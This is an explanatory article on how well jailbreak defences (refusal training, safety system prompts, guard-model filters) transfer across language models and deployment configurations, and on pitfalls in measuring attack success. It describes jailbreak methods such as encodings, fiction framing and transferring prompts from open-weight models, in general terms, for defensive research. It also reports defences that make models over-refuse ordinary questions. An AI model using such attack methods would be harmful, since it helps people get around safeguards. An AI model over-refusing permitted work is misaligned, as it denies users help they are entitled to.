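# How well defences against jailbreaking transfer across language models and deployment configurations

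## What it means for a jailbreak defence to transfer

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model give harmful help that it would normally refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. Companies that offer language models defend against jailbreaks by training the model to refuse, putting protective instructions ahead of the user's message, or filtering inputs and outputs. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) observes that researchers design and validate most defences on a single model. Other people then use these defences on other models, with other instructions, and against attackers the original tests did not include. A defence transfers to the extent that it remains effective when the model, instructions or attackers change.

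### Why safety-trained models still have jailbreaks

A language model is first trained to predict text, using an enormous corpus. Its developer then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. The model keeps the abilities it has learned to refuse to use, and a jailbreak is an attempt to get it to use them without triggering a refusal. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes jailbreaks as direct attacks, in which the attacker is the user. Instructions that a third party hides in a web page or document for the model to read are a separate problem.

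The usual explanation of why safety training fails comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two causes. The first is competing objectives. Models are trained to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker can write a request that makes refusal conflict with the other two objectives, for instance by demanding a style of answer that leaves little room for a refusal. The second is mismatched generalisation. The original training corpus is far broader than the safety training, so a model can interpret some kinds of input, such as requests in an unusual encoding, that it never learned to refuse. Attacks based on these ideas worked on more than 96% of the harmful requests that Wei and colleagues put to OpenAI and Anthropic models from spring 2023. Those models are long out of date, but NIST still sorts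 manual jailbreaks under the same two headings.

Mismatched generalisation gives a reason to doubt that defences transfer. If safety training covers only some kinds of input, the gaps depend on what each developer included and may differ between models. Wei and colleagues also argued that a safety mechanism must be as sophisticated as the model it protects, because otherwise attackers can exploit abilities that the model has and the mechanism lacks. A filter that is good enough for a weak model could therefore fail to protect a stronger one.

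Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, look for the cause in the architecture. They treat the change from a harmful prompt to its jailbreak version as a continuous path through the space of numerical inputs. At any point on the path, some directions alter what the model takes the request to mean, and others leave that meaning alone. A refusal-escape direction leaves the harmful meaning alone and still pushes the model from refusing towards answering. In simplified symbols,

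R = P(J\*Y)

where Y is a direction in the model's final hidden state that separates answering from refusing, J\* carries Y back to the input (it is the adjoint of the Jacobian, the model's matrix of derivatives), and P strips out whatever would change the harmful meaning. A model whose refusals depended on meaning alone would have R = 0 for every harmful input.

Chen and colleagues prove that R splits exactly into contributions from the model's components. The contributions from normalisation, from the residual connections that carry signals past each layer, and from a mismatch at the output vanish only under special conditions. The attention and feed-forward layers would have to cancel them while still answering harmless questions, which creates a trade-off between safety and usefulness. The argument is local and first-order, and it assumes that "harmful meaning" corresponds to a definite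 set of directions at each input, so it falls far short of proving that every model can be broken. But it fits the suspicion about transfer, because R depends on the weights and the exact input, so two models, or one model under two sets of instructions, may not share the same weak directions.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tried a fixed set of mostly public techniques for *AI Security Leaderboard*. They found many universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

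### Where a defence can act

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) divides defences into six stages, in the order a request reaches them. A defence's stage largely determines what someone has to do to transfer it to another target model (the model that the defence protects and the attack is aimed at).

| Stage | Plain example | Moving it to another model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals | Somebody must train the other model too |
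| Input filter | A guard model, a separate model that classifies text, blocks a harmful message before the target sees it | The same filter fits in front of any model |
| Input modification | The deployer adds a safety reminder to the instructions around the user's message | The text copies over, but the new model may react to it differently |
| Inference | Software steers the model's choice of each next word away from harmful continuations | The software needs access to the new model's internals |
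| Output revision | A second model rereads the draft answer and rewrites or withdraws it | The same reviser can read any model's drafts |
| Output filter | A guard model reads the question and the answer together and blocks harmful pairs | The same filter fits behind any model, though the answers now have a different style |

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, divide defences more coarsely, into those that work on the prompt and those that work on the model. This division may be more useful to a company that rents a model over the internet, since such a company usually cannot change the model's weights. Luo and Han test only input filters, input modification and output filters, because these stages are the easiest to apply in practice.

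A defence that is easy to copy to another model may not work there. Both its strength and its main drawback, over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests), can change. A safety reminder that causes little over-refusal in one model might make a more cautious model refuse to answer a nurse's question about overdoses. A defence that blocks just as many attacks on the new model but also turns away far more ordinary users has transferred only in part.

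### One notation for three questions

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. A judge, which may be a rule, a model or a person, decides what counts as success. Judges make mistakes, and researchers compute the rate in several ways. The residual ASR is the ASR that remains with a defence in place.

Most studies treat ASR as a function of a model and an attack. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, add a third argument for the state that earlier context puts the model in, on the grounds that people rarely use a deployed model with no context at all. The main source of such context is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model before the user's first message. Park and colleagues keep this apart from sampling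 settings, such as temperature, and from runtime settings, such as compressed weights. It is convenient here to put all of these into one deployment configuration, together with tools, reasoning mode, filters and the form of access: everything around the weights when the model is in use. With a fourth argument for the defence, the quantity of interest is

ASR(model, attack, configuration, defence)

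or ASR(m, a, c, d) for short, with d = ∅ when there is no defence. "Transfer" can then mean a change in any one of the first three arguments while the rest stay fixed. Suppose that a firm has written a safety reminder for a model A and tested it there.

- Another model: the firm puts the same reminder on model B. The comparison is between ASR(A, a, c, d) and ASR(B, a, c, d).
- Another configuration: the firm keeps model A and the reminder, but turns the product from a general chatbot into a tutor with web search. The comparison is between ASR(A, a, c₁, d) and ASR(A, a, c₂, d).
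- Another attacker: nothing in the product changes, and somebody tries a technique that the tests did not include. The comparison is between ASR(A, a₁, c, d) and ASR(A, a₂, c, d).

A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. A reminder could work on a dozen models and still fail on all of them against a new attack.

Experiments do not always separate the arguments. A protective system prompt is both a defence and part of the configuration, so d has to stand for the measure under study and c for everything else. Changing the model often changes the configuration too. Helm and colleagues reached their 82 models through a commercial service and counted a block by the provider as a refusal. This is sensible, but it means that some of their "models" may be a model plus whatever filter the provider had installed.

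The attack is harder still to hold fixed. An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs or adjusts with the particular defence in view, so a changes whenever d does. A test that adds a defence and replays the old attacks measures protection against an opponent who has not noticed the defence. (Wei and colleagues use "adaptive" more loosely, for an attacker who adjusts to the model's replies.)

### Defence transfer and attack transfer

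Helm and colleagues give the "another model" question an exact form. Take a set of candidate defences and let d_A be the one that leaves the lowest ASR on model A. The transfer from A to B is then the drop in ASR that d_A produces on B:

Δ(A → B) = ASR(B, a, c, ∅) − ASR(B, a, c, d_A)

As a hypothetical example, if attacks succeed on B 40% of the time without a defence and 15% with the defence chosen on A, the transfer is 25 percentage points. Helm and colleagues use "model" and "system" interchangeably, so A and B can also be the same weights under two system prompts, in which case the formula measures transfer to another configuration.

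Δ can be negative, because a text that lowers A's ASR may raise B's. It can never exceed B's undefended ASR, so a model that resists 94% of attacks without a defence can show a transfer of at most 6 points, even if the defence works perfectly. Δ also doesn't measure whether B could have done better with a defence of its own. That requires a comparison with d_B, the best candidate on B itself. If d_B would have brought the rate down to 10%, using A's defence leaves it 5 points higher. This gap cannot be negative when both rates come from the same candidates and the same attacks, and it is probably more useful than Δ for someone deciding whether to tune a new defence for B.

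Attack transfer is distinct from defence transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines it as the ability of a jailbreak prompt optimised on one model to elicit harmful behaviour from others, even those with a different architecture or training data. NIST distinguishes universal attacks, which work across many requests, from transferable attacks, which work beyond the model on which they were found. It also warns that an attacker can develop a prompt on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and then use it against a closed one.

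A defence may not transfer between two models even if attacks do. The models may share a weakness because they learned from similar text, but a defence prompt chosen on model A works through A's particular response to its wording, and model B may respond differently. Helm and colleagues treat the transfer of defences as an open empirical question that earlier work on attack transfer had not studied.

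### Who is attacking, and with what access

"Another attacker" is too vague to test without a threat model, which is a statement of who might attack, what they want, what access and skill they have, and how much effort they can put in. Researchers commonly sort access into three levels.

An attacker with black-box access can only send messages and read replies. An attacker with grey-box access also sees some of the model's internal numbers, typically the probability of each possible next word. These can show that a change of wording has brought the model closer to complying even while it still refuses. An attacker with white-box access has the model's full weights, and can calculate which changes to the input will help most, retrain the model until it stops refusing, or run it on a private machine without the deployer's filters. NIST distinguishes knowledge of a model from control over it,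 since customers who buy fine-tuning of a closed model can change weights they never see.

Even text-only attackers can differ widely in what they control. Wei and colleagues' attacker could type into a chat window but could not change the system prompt or the earlier conversation. Timm and colleagues count the system prompt, message history, user's message, tool definitions and results, and follow-up messages as places where an attack can enter. A programmer with direct access to a model can often write in most of these places, while a chatbot customer can usually write in only one. Changing the configuration can therefore change what an attacker can do. NIST lists limits on access, such as withholding word probabilities, among the possible defences.

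Luo and Han study only single-message, text-only attacks, on the grounds that techniques that work under these limits also work under looser ones. This is true of attacks, but the inference is reversed for defences. A defence that holds against a single message may fail against a long conversation, and it offers no assurance against someone who has the model's weights.

### Why the question matters in practice

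Many products now run on a small number of models, and the organisation that builds a product is often not the one that trained its model. Each builder writes its own system prompt and connects its own tools, so a popular model may run under thousands of configurations. Most builders inherit the model's safety training, and often a filter, from someone who tested them in a different setup.

Helm and colleagues call it impractical to retest defences fully for every configuration, given how many there now are. An evaluation often takes thousands of adversarial prompts, tuning a defence means repeating the evaluation for each candidate, and in principle both have to be redone for every new set of weights or system prompt. It is hard to find out how much retesting deployers actually do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that policymakers have limited access to information about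 how developers and deployers test their systems, and it names the shortage of evidence on how safeguards perform across diverse real uses as a key challenge.

Timm and colleagues warn that an attacker stopped by one model's safeguards can look for a model with weaker ones. The same reasoning applies when many products use the same model, because an attacker needs only the configuration in which the inherited defence is weakest.

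## How the strength of a defence is measured

Two values of ASR(m, a, c, d) are comparable only if they measure the same thing, and published values often don't. Researchers choose how many attempts the attacker gets, which harmful requests to use and who scores the answers. Any of these choices can change the rate more than the defence does.

### One attempt or many

Suppose a test has G harmful requests and allows N attempts at each. Let S(g, n) be 1 if the judge counts attempt n at request g as a success, and 0 otherwise. Luo and Han distinguish three ways of turning these scores into a rate:

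- Averaged over attempts: ASR_avg = (1/GN) Σ_g Σ_n S(g, n)
- Any success in N attempts: ASR@N = (1/G) Σ_g max_n S(g, n)
- Any success among V variants of the attack: ASR_ens = (1/G) Σ_g max_v S(g, v)

In the last formula v numbers the variants, which might be the same request in several languages.

The average success rate per attempt (ASR_avg) can be far lower than the share of requests that succeed at least once in 20 attempts (ASR@20). If every attempt on every request has an independent 5% chance of success, ASR_avg is 5%, but ASR@20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If one request in twenty always works and the rest never do, both rates are 5%. Calculating one rate from the other therefore requires data on individual requests.

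Changing the sampling settings can affect one-attempt and repeated-attempt success rates differently. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, tested two Llama 2 chat models from 2023 under 49 settings, drawing 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests per setting. The success rate for single answers stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). The share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A deployer who raises the temperature could therefore see no change in a one-attempt test, even though the product has become easier to break for somebody who keeps trying.

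The number of attempts also affects how strong a defence looks. A defence that cuts an attack's chance of success per attempt from 20% to 5% reduces ASR_avg by three-quarters. Over 20 independent attempts, however, the chance that at least one succeeds falls only from 99% to 64%, and over 100 attempts it is above 99% with or without the defence.

### Unequal budgets

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat that Huang and colleagues published in 2023. The reported attack success rate (ASR) was 89% for an attack that varies the sampling settings and 31% for one that optimises a string of characters. The 89% in effect counts a request as a success if any of 392 answers succeeds, while the 31% is based on one answer per request. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. Chouldechova and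 colleagues liken this to comparing survival rates for two treatments after different numbers of years.

With enough attempts, an attacker may not need a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. None succeeded on a single attempt. When they asked each one 100 times at an ordinary temperature, half the requests produced at least one answer that their most demanding judge counted as harmful. An informal check by hand gave 42%. A fair test of a jailbreak therefore gives the plain request the same number of attempts.

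Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing their budgets. On the Vicuna model, an attack that automatically rewrites the request beat a fiction-based attack by 64% to 32% when the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 answers per request and the fiction-based attack only one. When both were limited to five answers, the fiction-based attack won by 66% to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

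Luo and Han fix the total number of queries per request within each group of similar attacks, so an attack with more variants gets fewer repeats of each. They give plain requests the same budgets. Raising the budget from 5 to 80 queries increased the share of plain requests that succeeded from 58% to 98% on Vicuna, but only from 7% to 11% on GPT-4o. A comparison of two models may therefore depend heavily on how persistent the tester assumes the attacker is.

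### How the baseline shapes the verdict

Suppose that the same defence goes onto three models, with these results:

| Model | ASR without defence | Residual ASR | Points removed | Proportion removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 40 | 80% |
| B | 20% | 15% | 5 | 25% |
| C | 6% | 1% | 5 | 83% |

The defence does better on A than on B by every measure, but the size of the difference varies. It removes eight times as many percentage points from the attack success rate (ASR) on A as on B, and about three times the proportion, but the residual ASR is only five points lower on A. C has the best result of the three by proportion removed and by residual ASR, but the defence removes no more points on C than on B.

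A deployer needs the residual ASR to decide whether a product is safe enough. The proportion removed better shows whether the defence still works as it did on the original model, but it becomes erratic when the baseline is near zero. Points removed, the quantity Δ that Helm and colleagues use for transfer, is the number of harmful answers prevented per hundred requests. Readers can compute all three measures if a paper reports the rates with and without the defence.

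In real data, the choice of measure affects how a defence compares across models. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Security Cube, a framework that scores attacks, defences and judges on several measures each. Its "defence success rate" is the proportion of successful attacks that a defence prevents. The paper tests five defences against 13 attacks on two small open models, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Llama 3 8B. Against an attack that mutates ready-made templates, a safety reminder in the system prompt prevented 70% of the successes on Mistral and 93% on Llama. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on Mistral and 23% on Llama, so the reminder lowered the success rate by about 60 percentage points on Mistral and about 21 on Llama. With the reminder, the attack still succeeded roughly 25% of the time on Mistral and 1.5% on Llama.

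Averaged over all 13 attacks, the reminder removed 31% of successes on Mistral and 91% on Llama. Xu and colleagues suspect that it relies on safety training that is weaker in Mistral. A guard model's averages were closer, at 69% on Mistral and 58% on Llama, but its results differed more on some attacks. For requests in an unusual encoding, it removed 90% of successes on Mistral and 22% on Llama. These averages give weak attacks as much weight as strong ones. One of the attacks that the reminder stopped completely on Llama had worked only 11% of the time without the reminder.

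### How much a small test can show

An attack success rate p measured over n requests has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 20 requests and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points, so the usual 95% margin is about 22 points either way. If 2 of 20 requests succeed, the 95% Wilson interval, which suits small counts, runs from about 3% to 30%. A model with a true rate of 14% would still show no successes in 20 requests about one time in twenty. Reducing the margin to 5 points at a 50% rate takes about 385 requests.

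In a 20-request test, the improvement on model B from 20% to 15% would be a change from four successful attacks to three. A tester who uses the same requests with and without the defence can do a paired test, such as McNemar's, which uses only the requests whose outcome changed. On model A, eight requests might go from success to failure and none the other way. If the defence had no effect, a split that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. A single changed request on model B is too few to show that the defence had an effect.

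Repeating each request many times reduces the noise from random sampling but not from the choice of requests, since 50 answers to each of 20 requests still cover only 20 requests. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) accounts for both kinds of noise by running each test with ten random seeds and resampling the requests. Repetition can also show how consistent an attack is. Xu and colleagues generated ten versions of each attack for the same question, and the attack with the highest average ASR was also the least consistent.

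The spread of results across models and configurations matters most for measuring transfer. An average residual attack success rate of 8% over ten models could mean 8% on each, or 80% on one and zero on the other nine. Researchers should publish the rate for every model, or at least the range and the worst case, with uncertainty intervals. The worst of many results is partly due to chance, so they should retest it on new requests.

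### Errors by the judge

More data will not correct a judge's systematic mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues scored attacks that use languages with little training data on three small open models. A keyword judge, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase, gave an ASR of 96.0%. A classifier trained on human preferences gave 62.7%. A language model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing gave 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

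Judges differ in more than strictness, so their rankings can disagree. For the fiction-based attack, the classifier detected no successes, while the language model gave a success rate of 37.3%. Changing the judge can also alter comparisons between models, and in one case it removed an apparent gap between two Llama models.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the error. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

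measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two models both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. On one model, it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, which gives a measured ASR of 46%. On the other, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives a measured ASR of 60%, so the judge's errors alone create a 14-point gap between the models.

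If a defence leaves the judge's error rates unchanged, the measured effect equals the true effect multiplied by TPR − FPR. With the second pair of figures, a true fall from 50% to 10% would appear as a fall from 60% to 36%. But a defence may also change the style of the answers, for instance by making the model give a warning before complying. The error rates then change too, and some or all of the measured improvement could be false.

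Allowing more attempts increases the effect of a judge's false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, independently each time, a perfectly safe model would have an ASR@20 of 64% (1 − 0.95^20).

Flawed test requests can also distort the measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included some that no reasonable policy would forbid, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the set's political activities category, only one was a clear violation of OpenAI's rules. Blocking the other nine would improve a defence's ASR, even though some of those blocks should count as over-refusal.

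Xu and colleagues check a judge by taking the difference between the attack success rate (ASR) it gives and the ASR that human raters give. This difference can be misleading, because attacks the judge wrongly counts as successes cancel out those it wrongly counts as failures. They also measure agreement between the judge and the raters on individual answers. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing a judge's error rates separately for each target model and attack, which researchers rarely do.

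### The MLCommons benchmark

In October 2026 MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, released a test that tries to control every step from the choice of requests to the final score. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) screened about 12,000 public prompts on 12 models. They kept prompts that drew an unsafe answer from at least two models and gave the highest rank to those that most models handled safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 prompts for each of eleven kinds of harm, giving 264 seed prompts.

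The design is paired. Eight open-weight systems answered the seed prompts as they stood and again after a jailbreak had transformed them. Maple and colleagues used twelve attacks but counted eleven, because the judge could not score one of them properly. The main measure is the Resilience Gap,

RG = NVR_baseline − NVR_attack

where NVR is the share of responses that do not violate the safety standard. A positive gap means that the attacks made the system less safe. Unlike Δ, the Resilience Gap compares attack with no attack on a finished system, so it cannot show how much any particular safeguard contributes.

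The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller systems (Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B) had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged close to zero. Maple and colleagues call the difference preliminary because they tested so few systems. Qwen 2.5 7B's gap may also have been inflated, because that model had helped to generate one of the attacks and to choose the settings for the others.

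Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues list several possible causes and cannot yet tell them apart:

- the system failed to understand the transformed prompt;
- the judge failed to decode a disguised harmful answer;
- the system recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused, whatever the prompt asked for;
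- the system was robust, or the way it generated text affected the result.

If a model resists an encoded prompt only because it doesn't understand the prompt, a more capable version may be vulnerable. A model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak may also refuse harmless requests in the same form, and the benchmark did not test for that.

The results by kind of harm show how much the baseline matters. Under attack, systems gave unsafe answers to 16.67% of prompts about violent crime and 16.05% of prompts about suicide and self-harm. Without an attack, the baseline rates were 1.56% and 14.06%, so the gaps are 15.11 and 1.99 points. The gaps differ greatly, although the systems were about equally unsafe under attack. Each baseline also comes from only 192 responses (24 prompts answered by eight systems), so the 1.56% represents three unsafe answers.

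The judge was a set of language models that scored each response on whether it treated the harm as acceptable and whether it gave practical help with it. The maximum score on either generally counted as a violation. Measured against human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. One person supplied most of those labels, after nine reviewers had tested their agreement on 40 responses.

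These error rates are hard to reconcile with the main results. With a false-alarm rate of 37.9%, even a perfectly safe system should appear unsafe 37.9% of the time, yet the measured rate under attack was 18.65%. The human-labelled responses were probably harder to judge than those in the benchmark, many of which may have been plain refusals. If so, the judge's error rate on the benchmark is unknown. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise, but consider the judge stable enough to grade systems relative to each other. They acknowledge that its errors may differ between systems, which would affect the grades too.

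The benchmark covers single text messages from an attacker who controls only the prompt. It leaves out multi-turn conversations, tools and agents, images, closed models, and attackers with access to the weights. Maple and colleagues keep the exact attacks secret so that developers cannot train against them, but this means outsiders need special access to check the results.

### What an attack costs

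ASR@10, the share of requests that succeed within ten attempts, does not show how many attempts were needed. A model that complies on the first attempt at every request and one that complies only on the tenth both have an ASR@10 of 100%. Ehghaghi and colleagues propose measuring the attacker's effort in computation instead. They add up the arithmetic operations that the target, the judge and any helper model carry out, and plot the share of successful requests against the total. One summary of the curve is the amount of computation at which half the requests have succeeded.

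Measuring the computation an attack needs can reveal differences that the attack success rate (ASR) hides. Under template attacks, the ASR after ten steps was 99% for the version of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and 94% for the one with 7 billion, but the larger model took nearly three times as much computation to reach 50% success. For an attack that optimises text using the model's weights, it took twenty times as much. Most of that increase probably comes from the model's size rather than better safety training, because each step on a model about fifteen times larger takes about fifteen times as much computation.

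Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared Qwen3 4B with a version that had extra safety training. The ASR of an attack that rewrites its prompts after each failure fell from 98% to 75%, and the computation it needed to reach 50% rose by more than 40%. The ASR of template attacks hardly changed, going from 86% to 83%, but they needed about 15% more computation. By both measures, the extra training made the model more vulnerable to the optimisation attack, whose ASR rose from 36% to 67%. A test therefore needs a range of attacks, whichever measure it uses.

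Computation measures an attacker's effort only roughly. An attacker who uses a commercial service has to pay for it and may be banned, and an attack by hand may use little computation but a great deal of skill, which testers can measure in expert hours. Even so, the differences in computation between attacks are too large to ignore. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, attacks used between about 900 and 444,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Ehghaghi and colleagues did not include attacks adapted to a particular defence, so they probably overestimate the effort a determined opponent would need.

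### What a defence costs

A defence that refuses everything has a residual ASR of zero, so tests also need to measure over-refusal, lost accuracy and running costs. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven defences on six small open models, mostly from 2024. Its safety test used plain unsafe questions without jailbreaks, so it provides little evidence about resistance to attack, but the paper is more informative about side effects.

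One defence makes the model examine a request for harmful intent before answering. These are its results on three of the models, without and with the defence:

| Model | Unsafe questions answered | Ordinary questions refused outright | Score on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% → 1.5% | 1.6% → 4.4% | 81% → 81% |
| Qwen2 7B | 15.0% → 0.5% | 1.6% → 36.6% | 80% → 50% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 28.0% → 1.0% | 2.0% → 67.7% | 55% → 1% |

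Judged only on safety, this defence transfers very well, but it would ruin a product that runs on Mistral. Another defence, a prompt that tells the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness, had inconsistent effects on safety. It cut the share of unsafe questions answered from 18% to 7.5% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the best result of any defence on that model, but raised it from 7.5% to 26% on Llama 3.1.

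In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a simple filter that rejects improbable text refused more than 40% of ordinary questions on every model and reduced unsafe answers by at most 3.5 percentage points. They recommend the filter as the default for general assistants because it preserves accuracy and takes little compute, but these results make that recommendation hard to accept. A different threshold might help, but a deployer would have to tune and test it on their own model.

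Results can also differ on how much a defence reduces a model's accuracy on ordinary tasks. Xu and colleagues found that a safety reminder in the system prompt caused little or no loss of accuracy on mathematics and logic. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a similar reminder left Mistral's mathematics score almost unchanged but cut Llama 3.1's from 81% to 48%. The models, the wording or the test set-up may explain the difference.

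Defences also vary widely in how much computation and delay they add. In Xu and colleagues' measurements, the reminder added 87 tokens and just over a second, while a defence that rewrites the model's answers added about 2,300 tokens and 30 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that a defence that runs several altered copies of each prompt raised energy use and delay on Llama 3.1 by more than 400%.

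## Experiments that move one defence between models

The most direct test of defence transfer is to tune a defence on one model and then try it, unchanged, on others. Helm and colleagues did this with 82 models from 24 providers, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their defence adds one worked example, a harmful request and another model's refusal of it, before every user message.

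### Placing models by their answers

Helm and colleagues suspected that a defence would work best on models that behave like the one it came from. To measure likeness, they put the same 2,622 requests to every model. Most were the final messages of attack conversations from a public benchmark, each sent on its own, and 254 were harmless requests in a similar style. Software then turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The distance between models A and B is

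D(A, B) = √( (1/M) Σ_j ‖x_Aj − x_Bj‖² )

where x_Aj is the embedding of A's answer to request j and M is the number of requests. Two models are close if they refuse the same requests in similar terms and answer the rest in similar ways. Calculating D takes only the models' answers, so it works for closed models too. A standard technique, multidimensional scaling, can then turn the table of distances into a map with a few dimensions.

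The transfer experiment had four steps.

1. Helm and colleagues collected 220 candidate examples, 20 for each of eleven kinds of harm. The refusals came from five cautious models. Claude 3 Haiku supplied 100 of them, because it tends to explain why it is refusing.
2. They picked 23 development models. Thirteen were central to groups of similar models, and the other ten were random.
3. On each development model, they tried all 220 examples against 99 attacks and kept the one that left the lowest ASR.
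4. They applied each winning example to 30 randomly chosen models, using 550 attacks, and recorded how far the ASR fell. This fall is the quantity Δ defined earlier.

The analysis covers 51 targets that were not development models and had received at least three of the winning examples. A keyword judge and GPT-4o-mini each scored the answers, with GPT-4o-mini assessing whether they gave substantive help. Without a defence, the average attack success rate was 51% by the keyword judge and 23% by GPT-4o-mini, but the two ranked the models in much the same order.

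### How much the source model matters

| Result | Keyword judge | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between distance and ASR reduction | −0.88 | −0.82 |
| ASR reduction with the nearest development model's example | 32.7 points | 22.1 points |
| ASR reduction with an example from the same provider's model | 28.6 points | 21.2 points |
| Share of the benefit of all 23 development models that three well-chosen ones recover | 93% | 99% |

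The further a target was from the development model, the less the example helped. Helm and colleagues sorted model pairs by distance into ten groups and calculated the rank correlations across those groups. A correlation of −1 would mean that the reduction shrank from each group to the next more distant one. Because the correlations describe group averages, distance may be a much poorer guide for any single pair.

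A model's provider was a poor substitute for the map as a guide to which models are alike. On the 30 targets that had a development model from the same provider, there was no statistically detectable difference under the keyword judge between an example tuned on a same-provider model, one tuned on a random development model, and an untuned one drawn at random from the pool. The defence still worked, with the same-provider example removing 28.6 points, but an arbitrary refusal seems to have done about as well. This suggests that most of the protection comes from showing the model any refusal and very little from searching for the best one. With only 30 targets, the comparison could have missed a real advantage of a point or two. GPT-4o-mini's scores did show a modest advantage for examples tuned on a random development model over untuned ones.

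The small gain from tuning is not surprising. A success rate of 30% over 99 attacks has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the lowest of 220 such rates reflects luck as well as quality.

The nearest model's example was the only choice that did significantly better than the same-provider one. By the keyword judge, it did better on 14 of the 30 targets, worse on 8 and the same on 8, with a median gain of 8.7 points and a median loss of 0.8. Its average advantage was 4.1 points, or about 23 attacks out of 550. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the advantage shrinks to 0.9 points, or about five attacks. The keyword judge may overstate the benefit of this defence, because a model that has just read a refusal is more likely to use the stock refusal phrases that the judge checks for. Replacing an evasive answer with a stock refusal would then count as an improvement, even if GPT-4o-mini had already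 counted the evasive answer as harmless.

The advantage over same-provider transfer also depends on how the map is built. For each target, Helm and colleagues used the number of dimensions that had worked best on the other targets. This is statistically fair, but it requires transfer results that a deployer wouldn't have. When they tuned the map on the development models alone, they got eight dimensions, and the advantage fell to 2.0 points by the keyword judge and 0.7 by GPT-4o-mini, neither of which is significant at the 5% level. The advantage over a random development model, however, appeared in every version of the map they tried.

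For the fifteen targets that received all 23 development models' examples, using the one example that turned out best overall worked about as well as using the map. Giving every target that example reduced the ASR by 28.2 points under the keyword judge, compared with 27.6 for matching each target to its nearest development model. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, both approaches reduced it by 15.0 points. A single example was the best available choice for about 40% of targets. Helm and colleagues conclude that the quality of the examples limits performance more than the choice of development model does. The map is still useful because a deployer can't know in advance which example will turn out best, and nearest-model matching came close to that example's results without this knowledge.

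The finding about three development models comes from the same 15 targets. The 93% and 99% are less impressive than they look because they are shares of the whole reduction, including the part that any refusal example would produce. The three models also had little variety to cover, since a clustering of the 82 models put 67 in one group, 12 (largely reasoning models and small to mid-sized open ones) in another, and three unusually cautious ones in a third.

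One of those three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raises a further doubt about the effect of distance. It was among the 23 development models, and its ASR was zero without any defence. The 220 examples could hardly differ on a model that already refused everything, so its "best" example must have been nearly arbitrary. It is also far from most other models on the map. Development models like this would make transfer seem to weaken with distance even if distance itself did no harm, and random choice would select them more often than nearest-model matching does. How much of the effect this explains is unclear.

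### One model under 100 system prompts

Helm and colleagues repeated the exercise with a single set of weights, Gemma 3 4B, under 100 system prompts written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Some prompts set out safety rules, while others gave the model a persona, a tone, an output format or a specialist subject. The undefended ASR ranged from 22.1% to 79.6% across the prompts. A rate measured on Gemma 3 4B under one prompt is therefore a poor guide to its rate under another.

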